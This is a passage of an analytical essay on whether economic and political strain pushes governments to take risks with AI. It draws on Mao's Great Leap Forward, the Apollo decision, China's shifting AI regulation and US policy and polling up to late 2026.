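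Mao had plenty of warning about the dangers, including the famine of 1956. In February 1958 the party expelled officials in Gansu province who had said that a hundred villagers died for every 50,000 hectares of land irrigated. That month people began to starve in one Yunnan county, where visiting doctors were too frightened to name hunger as the cause of their patients' swelling. But Mao and his followers had made it dangerous to tell the truth, so at first he may not have understood the scale of the risk.

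Ignorance is a weaker excuse for Mao's later decisions. From late 1958 he tried to curb some excesses without questioning the policy itself. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in July 1959, Mao took it as a personal attack and renewed the drive. He acted decisively against the famine only in autumn 1960. This stage does resemble gambling for resurrection in a failing war. Mao had staked his prestige on the Leap, and Dikötter says Mao attacked his critics to protect his position.

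### The decision to go to the Moon

American confidence in a Moon landing also came before the decision to attempt one, but didn't lead to it. In February 1961 a NASA working group concluded that a landing needed no "invention or breakthrough" and would cost about $7 billion. President Dwight Eisenhower had already refused to pay for one, after a committee put the cost at between $26 billion and $38 billion on top of $8 billion for the first stage of the programme. His successor, John F. Kennedy, was no more enthusiastic. On 22 March he declined to restore the money for the Apollo spacecraft, according to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*.

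On 12 April the Soviet Union put the first person, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit. Two days later Kennedy asked his advisers how to catch up, and on 20 April he asked for a space programme that promised dramatic results and "in which we could win". On 8 May his officials recommended a Moon landing, explicitly for national prestige, and he announced the goal on 25 May. The timing strongly suggests that rivalry with the Soviet Union drove the decision.

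The United States was behind in the space race, but it didn't have to cut corners to catch up. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised that a Moon landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so their existing lead gave them little advantage. Kennedy chose a goal distant enough that the two countries started nearly level. A state behind in AI could also choose a different goal from its rival's, if it believed it could tolerate coming second in the original race.

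Domestic economic strain seems to have mattered little. The country was emerging from a recession and unemployment was about 7%, yet Logsdon doesn't give this as a reason for the decision. Garber's *Multiple Means to an End* compares four explanations, based on competition with the Soviets, a personal vision of space, attempts at cooperation, and Kennedy's character. None is about unemployment, though Garber mentions that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted work for aerospace contractors that his planned defence cuts would hurt.

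Political trouble is a better candidate. On 17 April Cuban exiles trained by the Central Intelligence Agency landed at the Bay of Pigs, and the invasion failed within days. American Spacecraft's *The Soviet Challenge Renewed* quotes Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who thought the president felt some pressure "to get something else in the foreground", which is close to diversion. But Kennedy had already asked how to catch up with the Soviets three days before the landing, the embarrassment came from abroad, and he didn't face an election for more than three years. The failure probably hurried a choice that Gagarin's flight had already made likely.

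Kennedy also explored cooperation while preparing to compete. In the week before his speech, his brother Robert and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, sounded out Soviet officials about joint work in space. In June Kennedy proposed a joint Moon landing to Khrushchev, who tied the idea to disarmament. Kennedy proposed one again in 1963. A government that wants prestige can share a victory more easily than one that fears what the winner would do. If leaders in an AI race expect the winner to dominate everyone else, such offers will be harder to make and to believe.

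Kennedy accepted real but limited dangers when he committed the country to a Moon landing before any American had orbited the Earth. NASA expected its accelerated ten-year plan to cost $33.7 billion through 1970. Astronauts might die, and the programme might fail in public, but none of this threatened the survival of the United States or the Soviet Union. The Moon decision is therefore good evidence that rivalry can make a government spend heavily and hurry, but not that it makes a government risk catastrophe.

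Two cases can't show how often strain or rivalry leads to a gamble. Both drives are famous, and a fair test would also include troubled governments that started no such drive. Eisenhower faced the shock of Sputnik and a recession in 1958 but still refused to race to the Moon, so neither pressure was enough by itself. Mao's motives are hard to establish while the party's central archives remain closed. Governments directed both drives, though private contractors built hardware for Apollo. In AI development, companies make many of the main decisions themselves. Neither drive relied on a technology that could escape its makers' control.

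### What would count for each position

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles with the country's view of its technological position and its economy. The effects of these two views are easiest to separate when only one of them changes.

| What happens | If strain makes leaders gamble | If strain makes leaders cautious | If rivalry matters more |
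|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment or unrest rises and the gap with the rival stays the same | Safety rules loosen and untested systems go into use | Rollout slows, job protection grows, and the government may offer the rival a deal | Little change |
| The rival makes a breakthrough while the country is calm | Little change | Little change | The government shortens testing and speeds up frontier development |
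| Both happen at once | Bigger cuts to safety than in a calm year | Smaller cuts than in a calm year | About the same cuts as in a calm year |
| The rival verifiably slows down while domestic trouble continues | Risk-taking continues | Caution continues | Risk-taking falls |

These predictions apply only to governments that see the danger. If officials believe a system is safe, their haste is weak evidence of strain or rivalry. Private minutes showing that a president rejected a safer plan because of an approaching election would be much stronger evidence than a speech about winning the race.

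Higher spending on AI during a recession would be weak evidence of gambling for resurrection, because a government might want to create construction jobs, speed up growth or respond to its rival. The theory more specifically predicts that leaders likely to lose office should loosen safety rules more than secure leaders who face the same rival and the same unemployment. If secure leaders loosened them just as much, fear of losing office would be a poor explanation.

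Even good observations will be slow to show whether strain makes governments gamble on AI. Suppose that, if it does, they loosen safety rules in 60% of years of domestic strain. If only rivalry matters, suppose they still do so in 40% of those years, because the race continues in bad years too. Each loosening favours the strain explanation by only 1.5 to 1. Two independent cases would favour it by 2.25 to 1, and it would take six such cases to pass 10 to 1. China's top leaders have paid close attention to AI only since 2017, so there have been few troubled years to observe.

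## How China's AI policy has moved with strain at home

China's top leaders have been through two difficult times since they began to focus on AI in 2017, one during the pandemic and one after it. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods. They argue that the leadership loosens its control over AI companies and relies on them for growth when it thinks China is behind, and tightens control when it feels strong.

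| Period | Economic growth | How leaders saw China's AI | Rules on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | About 6.5% a year | Catching up | Minimal |
| 2020 to late 2022 | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Strong | Tightened |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Behind | Loosened |
| Since early 2025 | Weak | Strong again | Mixed |

The first period began with a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Cities and provinces used research parks and subsidies to compete for companies, and China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The Cyberspace Administration, which polices the internet and later wrote most of the AI rules, had only a marginal role.

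That changed in 2020. Regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. The Cyberspace Administration wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and then for deepfakes. Singer and Sheehan write that the party felt able to do this because an economy growing by 8.4% could absorb the damage, and because many in the party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important parts of AI. They believed this because Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition.

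Three shocks in about three months ended that confidence. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was better than anything Chinese companies had. In late November and December, people protested against the government's pandemic lockdowns, many of them holding up blank sheets of paper. The economy was also in its worst state for decades. Property companies were defaulting, some local governments could not pay salaries, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The government then stopped publishing the figure for a while.

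### What the regulators gave up in 2023

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on AI that generates text or images. The draft would have required developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data and of everything their systems produced, which nobody could do. Chinese scholars held meetings and published suggested amendments. The technology company Baidu, which had released a chatbot to a limited group of users a month earlier, quietly lobbied for similar changes.

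The final version came out in July. Developers now only had to take effective measures to improve their training data, and the rules exempted systems that were not offered to the public in China. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, signed second, ahead of five other bodies. The order of signatures is one sign of a ministry's influence in China, so the commission's position suggested that growth had become a higher priority.

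The timing complicates the idea that strain softened the rules. ChatGPT, the protests and the year of 3.1% growth all came before the strict April draft. If a weak economy were enough to make regulators lenient, the draft should have been lenient too. Perhaps the Cyberspace Administration was slow to notice that its superiors' priorities had changed, or perhaps the strain made those superiors more willing to listen, and companies and scholars then persuaded them to loosen the rules.

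It also matters what kind of rule the government relaxed. Nearly all of China's binding rules on AI in these years dealt with information.

| Measure | Date | Main concern | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | What people see online | Yes |
| Rules on deepfakes | In force January 2023 | Faked images, video and audio | Yes |
| Rules on generative AI | Final version July 2023 | What chatbots tell the public | Yes |
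| Safety commitments by 16 Chinese companies | Around January 2025 | Dangers from advanced models | No |
| Rules on labelling AI-generated content | Adopted March 2025 | Telling real content from fake | Yes |

China had few safeguards against catastrophic AI accidents to relax in 2023. The risk it accepted was that a chatbot might give someone a forbidden account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which would endanger only the party. Even the party may have thought this risk small. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials came to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a chatbot's mistake reaches one user while a post can reach millions. If so, the party risked little by relaxing the rules.

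Attention to catastrophic risk grew during the weak years. Senior Chinese academics close to the government began to write about humans losing control of AI. Chinese representatives attended the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and in July 2024 the party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Progress was slow. AI talks between Chinese and American officials in Geneva in May 2024 stalled. The Americans had sent technical experts, while the Chinese side consisted more of foreign affairs officials with other priorities. The 16 companies' commitments were voluntary. Still, if strain had made the leadership reckless, it would have had little reason to take up AI safety.

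### Weakness and lag moved together

Domestic strain and China's position in the AI race are the two likely causes of its AI policy from 2020 to 2024, but their effects are hard to tell apart. In 2021 the economy was booming and the leadership was confident about its technology, and in late 2022 the economy and that confidence both weakened at the same time. Officials would have loosened the rules in the same months whether they were responding to graduate unemployment or to ChatGPT.

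Annual growth figures offer slight evidence that the strictness of China's rules followed its leaders' opinion of Chinese technology much more closely than it followed growth. The crackdown on technology companies began in 2020, when growth was 2.3%, lower than in 2022. The loosening continued through 2023, when growth recovered to 5.4%. Between 2017 and early 2020, China had steady growth of about 6.5% and hardly any rules, while its leaders thought they were catching up.

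With only three periods, there is a one in eight chance that rules set strict or loose at random would have matched the confidence of China's leaders every time. A simpler explanation for the early period is that officials had not yet worked out what there was to regulate. The people who judged how confident the leaders felt also knew what the leaders did next, which may have influenced their judgments.

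The causes stopped moving together in early 2025, when the start-up DeepSeek released a model comparable to the best American ones. Leaders regained their confidence, but the economy did not recover. Growth was 4.6% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts* notes that the government's target for the year, 4.5% to 5%, was its lowest in decades. The weakness is mostly in household spending. Retail sales of goods grew by 1.1% over those nine months, while high-tech manufacturing grew by 14.3%.

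After DeepSeek's success, China's AI rules should have stayed loose if domestic strain determines how strict they are, and tightened if the leaders' view of the race does. The government has mostly tightened them. It adopted the labelling rules within weeks. Provincial officials reportedly began to screen DeepSeek's would-be investors, and some of its staff reportedly handed in their passports. The government had put off a general AI law during the catch-up years, but the journalist Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify* that the State Council, China's cabinet, said in May 2026 it was working on "comprehensive legislation".

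That favours race position, though less than it first appears to. Sheehan explains in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the labelling requirement, for example, first appeared in a 2021 regulation, and that officials refined it over four years that included both confident and anxious periods. A government that feared a rival would keep DeepSeek's engineers and secrets at home, whatever it thought about regulation. The new law also has a domestic cause, since courts faced a rising number of AI cases and lawyers wanted clearer rules.

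The government also kept promoting AI just as hard. Its "AI+" plan aims for 70% adoption in key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026). So since 2025 China has had more rules about content and secrecy while pushing faster to spread the technology, a combination that neither strain nor confidence alone would predict.

### Cameras after protests

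The effect of unrest is better documented for one kind of AI, facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and colleagues compared what local governments in China bought before and after unrest in their area. They took more than 9,000 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database built from news reports, and matched them by place and date with about three million government purchasing contracts.

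In the quarter after an incident, local governments bought noticeably more facial recognition software, along with the high-resolution cameras it needs. Beraja and colleagues also found that weather that tends to make protests more likely had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. This is consistent with the cameras deterring people, but the evidence is indirect, because places that buy many cameras probably also hire more police.

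The companies benefited too. In the two years after winning a government contract, a firm produced about 49% more software than before, including products for commercial customers, and was more likely to export. Firms without contracts did not seem to suffer. A local protest could therefore lead to more money and better products for Chinese AI companies.

This is the clearest evidence that domestic strain increases a government's investment in AI, but buying more AI doesn't necessarily mean taking more risk. A police department that installs cameras after a riot is buying technology that already works to make a bad outcome less likely, which is closer to taking out insurance than to gambling. The cameras can do great harm to the people they watch, but a failure does the government little harm and threatens no other country. The buyers were also local officials with local budgets, while companies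 and the central leadership make the decisions about the most powerful systems.

Beraja and colleagues compared places within China, so their results don't show what happens when the whole country is under strain at once, as it was in late 2022. The results also don't show that unrest helped China with the AI systems that matter most now. Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition before 2022, but ChatGPT still took them by surprise.

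The study may even weaken the case that strain makes leaders gamble. If surveillance calms unrest, a government with cameras has less to fear from the same riot than one without them, so its leaders have less need to take a desperate risk.

### Jobs become the worry

Youth unemployment in China is high, but in August 2026 it was no higher than a year earlier. The rate for people aged 16 to 24 was 18.9% in August 2025. It was 18.9% again in August 2026, the journalist 滕 (2026) reported in *国家统计局：8月全国城镇不包含在校生16-24岁劳动力失业率18.9%*. It fell to 17.2% in October, while the rate for people aged 30 to 59 was 3.9%, according to 东方财富网's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). These figures leave out students, so they can't be compared with the 21.3% recorded in June 2023, as ChinaTechNews' *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026) explains. The same report gives the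 June 2026 rate as 14.9%, the highest for any June since the government began leaving out students, and the number of new graduates in 2026 as a record 12.7 million.

Officials' view of AI's part in the problem changed more. Sheehan has twice asked roughly a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks from AI over the next decade. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. He calls the exercise very unscientific, but government documents shifted in the same direction. In 2024 an official framework on AI safety described AI as changing traditional views of employment. The 2025 version referred to a significant decline in demand for traditional labour.

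Sheehan traces the change partly to Wuhan, where Baidu was running driverless taxis. In June 2024 a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. A couple of weeks later a Baidu car hit a pedestrian, and the argument spread across Chinese social media. The authorities then held up Baidu's approvals for new vehicles and new cities for several months, according to Scanlon. Sheehan also heard that drivers had staged a kind of strike by booking the driverless cars and cancelling at the last minute, but he could find no record of it.

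In 2024, China's leaders still thought they were behind the United States and wanted to catch up, yet officials slowed a prominent use of AI when it angered drivers in Wuhan. So the caution doesn't seem to depend on feeling ahead, though this is one case and the freeze lasted only months.

Since then, the courts and labour authorities have made it harder to replace workers with AI. In a 2025 case in Beijing, a company lost a dispute with a worker it had dismissed because an automated system could do the job. The city's labour bureau published the decision as a model for similar disputes. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when circumstances outside its control have changed, but adopting AI doesn't count because it is the employer's own choice. Before dismissing a worker, a company must try to renegotiate the contract, retrain them or find them another position.

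A Hangzhou court applied the same reasoning to the case of a quality-control supervisor replaced by AI and ordered the company to pay 261,695 yuan (about $39,000), according to 新闻日日睇's *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026).

These rulings slow companies down but don't stop them. A company that saved 15,000 yuan a month by replacing a worker would recover the Hangzhou award in about a year and a half. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see the rulings as a way to gain time. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) reports that workers remain anxious, partly because the push to adopt AI comes from the top.

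The rulings also protect the wrong people if the aim is to reduce the most visible strain, because they help those who already have jobs. A company that can't cheaply dismiss its staff can still stop hiring, which shuts out the young graduates who make up much of China's unemployment problem.

In June 2026 the State Council issued an employment plan up to 2030, promising to stabilise jobs in labour-intensive industries, create new ones connected with AI and retrain workers. *China unveils 'employment-first' plan* (Huang, 2026) describes it as the latest in a flurry of measures after investment and retail sales fell in May. The article quotes an economist, Nie Riming, who thought the plan comprehensive but said that employment was "ultimately a growth issue". According to Nie, about 70% of unemployed young people in China are university graduates.

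The State Council went further on 23 October, when it published guidelines containing 18 tasks (full text in 第一财经, *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间*, 2026). Officials are to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to be cautious about how widely, intensively and quickly it spreads in labour-intensive industries. When they review a project that needs official approval to enter a market and could destroy many jobs, they must assess the risk to employment. They must also add AI to their plans for preventing mass unemployment. The State Council encourages companies to warn workers in advance and to try out a buffer period before anyone loses a job.

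Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, considers it new for a body with this much authority to call so clearly for slower adoption. He also judges that the government strongly favours spreading AI. The first of the 18 tasks is to press on with the AI+ plan. The guidelines contain no penalties or numerical limits, whereas the AI+ plan has targets with dates. A provincial official who has to choose between being prudent and reaching 70% adoption by 2027 therefore knows that Beijing can measure adoption more easily than prudence.

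Money may explain why the government chose caution. It could let AI spread quickly and support the people who lose their jobs, but local governments are short of funds and Xi Jinping has warned that generous welfare breeds idleness. Those constraints mostly rule out that approach, so slowing adoption is one of the cheaper ways left to avoid trouble. Here, strain seems to have limited the government's options and pushed it towards a safer one.

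Companies under the same strain have the opposite incentive. When customers spend little and profit margins shrink, replacing staff with software becomes an attractive way to cut costs. Many of the Chinese economists whom Farquharson surveyed fear a loop in which job losses reduce spending and weak spending pushes companies to replace still more workers. Scott Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the faster AI spreads, the faster it could unsettle society, perhaps before the government can respond. A weak economy could therefore lead companies to adopt AI faster while the state tries to slow adoption.

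Singer and Sheehan describe a pattern in which a weak economy leads Beijing to loosen its rules on AI. Beijing did so in 2023, but in 2026, with youth unemployment still very high, it added restrictions. The most likely reason is that officials saw AI mainly as a source of growth in 2023, and by 2026 they also saw it as a cause of unemployment. If so, whether strain loosens or tightens a government's control over AI may depend on whether leaders think the technology will relieve the strain or add to it.

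### Slower adoption is not a slower frontier

The October guidelines cover only the diffusion of AI. A factory in Guangdong may have to wait before it replaces its packers, but a laboratory in Hangzhou can still train a more capable model. The State Council even promises AI companies support from government investment funds and wants to build up open-source communities. Rules about replacing workers do little to stop a laboratory from losing control of an advanced system.

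The two kinds of speed are linked by money, since companies that sell less AI have less to spend on research. That link is weaker in China, where the state can fund what it wants. Slow progress at the frontier would not prove caution either, because a shortage of chips could slow a state as much as worry about safety. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the direction of Chinese development to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy, and Chinese developers are competing on things other than raw capability.

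The best test of China's caution about frontier AI is how it responds to proposals to slow down, and there were several in 2026. In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at the American AI company Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading companies said that safety might require slower development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing how to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

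China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, accused Amodei of hiding a plan to contain China behind talk of safety. A few days later, the newspaper published a report by Qi (2026). *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to hold China back, and that both were anxious because China was closing the gap.

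Chinese officials were angered mostly by an attack on the Communist Party and a demand for tighter export controls, rather than by the idea of slowing down. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) compares the reactions before and after Amodei's essay. Earlier calls for a slowdown got some coverage in Chinese media but no official statement. The government responded only when a proposal came with both the attack and the demand. Outside the government, Zhuang and Sheehan found scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work, but not outright rejection. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy told them privately that they were increasingly worried about the dangers of frontier systems and interested in slowing down as one response.

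Chinese leaders are familiar with the idea of losing control of AI. Xi told a Politburo study session in 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks, and officials have since discussed monitoring, warning and emergency systems for it. None of this limits how capable a Chinese model may be.

The objections that Zhuang and Sheehan describe are about rivalry, including who would gain from a slowdown and whether the Americans could be trusted. None concerns unemployment or unrest. This supports the view that race position and enmity shape China's decisions about frontier development, while domestic strain shapes its decisions about adoption. The support is limited, because a foreign ministry would be unlikely to admit publicly that worry about graduate unemployment had influenced its position, whether for or against a slowdown.

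If strain makes governments cautious, a troubled China might also offer the United States a deal, as it did with several neighbours during past crises at home. It has not done so yet, but Amodei's plan was a poor starting point. The plan would have had China accept an American lead and lose access to chips while its economy relied on high-tech industry for growth. A government worried about jobs had no reason to want that, so China's refusal is weak evidence of how it would answer a better offer.

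## How public discontent has affected AI policy in the United States

American voters are more worried about AI than the job market alone would explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.0% for November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. This overstates the improvement, because the share of adults working or looking for work dropped from 62.5% to 61.8%. If that share had held steady and the same number of people had jobs, unemployment would have been about 5.1%. Few of the people who left the labour force seem to have given up on finding work. The number of adults outside the labour force grew by 2.2 million over the year, but a total of only 328,000 people had stopped looking because they thought there were no jobs for them.

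Payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. The economist Dean Baker said in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that even 47,000 new jobs a month would keep unemployment from rising, since net immigration is close to zero. Pay is a clearer source of strain than weak hiring. Hourly wages rose by 3.0% in a year when prices rose by about 3.7%, so the average worker became slightly poorer (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026).

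Unemployment among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree was 2.4% in November, down from 2.9% a year earlier. That age range excludes most new graduates, who are the people most likely to be competing with AI for junior office work.

### How many layoffs AI has caused

Most figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts employers announce. According to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. More than half of that drop came from the government, which had announced roughly 300,000 cuts the year before.

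Job cuts blamed on AI, by contrast, rose 160% from a year earlier to 142,393 by the end of November, or 21% of all cuts, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). November alone accounted for 20,992 of them, or 28% of that month's cuts. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes the firm's chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI.

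These numbers are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Challenger's firm records the reasons employers give, and shareholders would rather hear that a company is reorganising around AI than that it is losing customers. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data didn't support the employers' explanation. Some of the cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The November figure was more than 16 times October's, which reflects the timing of a few large announcements more than the technology.

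Even if all 142,393 cuts were real and caused by AI, they would amount to fewer than one in 1,000 American jobs. The count could still leave out the most important effect, because a company can stop hiring graduates without announcing layoffs. 中财网 mentions studies that have found no mass unemployment so far, but more harm to people early in their careers.

### What voters say they want

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of randomly chosen respondents. Its negative results for three of them come from Semafor, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

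| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults interviewed | Negative about AI | Positive about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% | 34% |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 57% | 42% |

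The share of people who are positive about AI varies between polls mostly because some pollsters offer a middle answer, which 37% of Pew's respondents chose. Pew has asked nearly the same question since 2021, when worried people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. The ratio is now more than five to one.

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The 64% included most Republicans (54%) and 76% of Democrats. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The poll also found that 86% would require companies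 to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down.

Even so, AI may not decide many votes. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. AI companies issued public warnings after the poll, so the 6% may have grown. But a politician who ignored those voters in the spring probably risked little.

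### Limits on data centres

Opposition has had its most direct effect on data centres, because they need land, water and electricity, and local officials have a say over all three. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a September survey of 1,000 people, 65% opposed a data centre in their own community and 11% supported one. Republicans opposed it by 52% to 18%. Opponents cited water and other natural resources, disruption, electricity bills and distrust of the industry. ABC News found that about two-thirds opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, so the opposition is not limited to people's own communities.

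In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre after residents objected to the water it would use. The developer continued the project outside the city.

This kind of resistance could affect frontier development in a way that China's job-protection rules don't. An American town that refuses a data centre turns away computing power that laboratories need to train their next models. The effect is probably small while other towns accept what Tucson turned down, but it would grow if states began to refuse as well.

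### State laws and a bill that counts layoffs

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. In September 2025 California required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. New York passed a similar law that December. Voters had given legislators room to act. 65% of Annenberg's respondents, including majorities of both parties, later said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Neither law addresses unemployment, though, and fear of disasters or distrust of companies explains them better than economic strain does.

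In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the best-known federal bill on job losses. It would only require companies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. That would produce better numbers than Challenger's, but it wouldn't stop anyone from being replaced. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Xinhua that he expects the Democrats, who won control of Congress in November 2026, to offer job incentives and training. Those would help people adjust to AI without slowing its development.

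### Three decisions

In January 2025, on the first day of his second term, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, so it can't have been a response to DeepSeek's R1 model, which was released the same day. Transformer quotes David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, arguing that R1 proved Trump right. Political insecurity can't have been the reason either, since Trump had just won an election. The general rivalry with China may have influenced the promise, and so may the party's dislike of regulation and its new allies in Silicon Valley. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had each given $1 million to the inauguration fund.

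In May 2025, the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop its version of the ban. Later that month the administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan's first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance, and the plan discourages states from regulating AI. On 11 December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

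The order's timing does not show that domestic strain encouraged a gamble. Unemployment had risen to about 4.5% by then, but Trump's allies had wanted the same thing in May. Rivalry with China was the official justification and may have been sincere, but it had been just as strong in July, when it failed to persuade 99 senators. Lobbying explains the details better. Companies had been citing China to oppose state regulation since at least 2024, when a campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill would let China take the lead. In August 2025 that firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. Public anger did affect the order's exceptions. The national law it called for would leave alone state rules on child safety and most of those on data centres, two subjects that voters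 of both parties were complaining about.

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the House election, Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published the same day, found that 34% of registered voters approved of Trump's performance, Democrats led by 12 points in the House race, and 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI.

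Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", so voters' worries and the companies' own warnings are both plausible reasons for holding a safety event at all. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes that Trump resisted company leaders' calls for a slowdown because China might gain an advantage.

The terms suit the industry more than the voters. The 86% in Quinnipiac's poll wanted the government to *require* safety standards, but the accord requires nothing. At the same meeting, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local objections and promised that the companies would be good for the places where they built, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as self-policing, pressing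 ahead and projecting optimism. Reuters reported in early December that the companies had until 31 December, well after the election, to hire their auditors, though that may only be because hiring auditors takes time.

I would read this differently if the accord had slowed anything down, or if Trump had used his unpopularity as a reason to remove safeguards.

Trump removed the most safeguards when he was newly elected and accepted voluntary ones when he was unpopular. The theory of gambling for resurrection predicts roughly the opposite order, though a second-term president is a poor test of it because he can't run again.

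### China as an answer to critics

Voters rank AI priorities differently from officials. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect workers and to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Appeals to rivalry with China have therefore done little to unite the public behind faster development, which fits Coser's condition that everyone must see the enemy as a threat to themselves.

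Some people use the rivalry with China to discredit Americans who object to data centres. Doug Kelly runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta has funded. According to Transformer, Kelly claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. But people in Tucson had their own reason to object, because they live in a desert.

### Who carries the risk

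Investors, rather than voters, pay for most American frontier development, and they don't bear all of the possible losses. Suppose that a company is worth 100. If it releases a system early, there is a 90% chance that its value rises by 30 and a 10% chance of an accident that destroys the company and does 500 of damage to other people. Shareholders can lose only what they own, so for them the release is worth

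0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100 = +17.

If we count the damage to everyone else, it is worth 27 − 0.1 × 600 = −33. If the company had to insure against that damage, a fair premium would be 50, and the company would wait.

This example involves no unemployed voters or leaders about to lose power, and the company would take the gamble even in a contented country. Strain matters only through the politicians who could demand insurance or safety tests, because a weak job market gives them a reason not to. Rainey credits massive AI investment with helping manufacturing, which has added 117,000 jobs since December 2025. Employers blamed AI for slightly more job cuts than that over roughly the same period. A president who slowed data centre construction would immediately eliminate some factory and construction jobs, while the jobs this might save are harder to identify.

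### Speeding up or slowing down before an election

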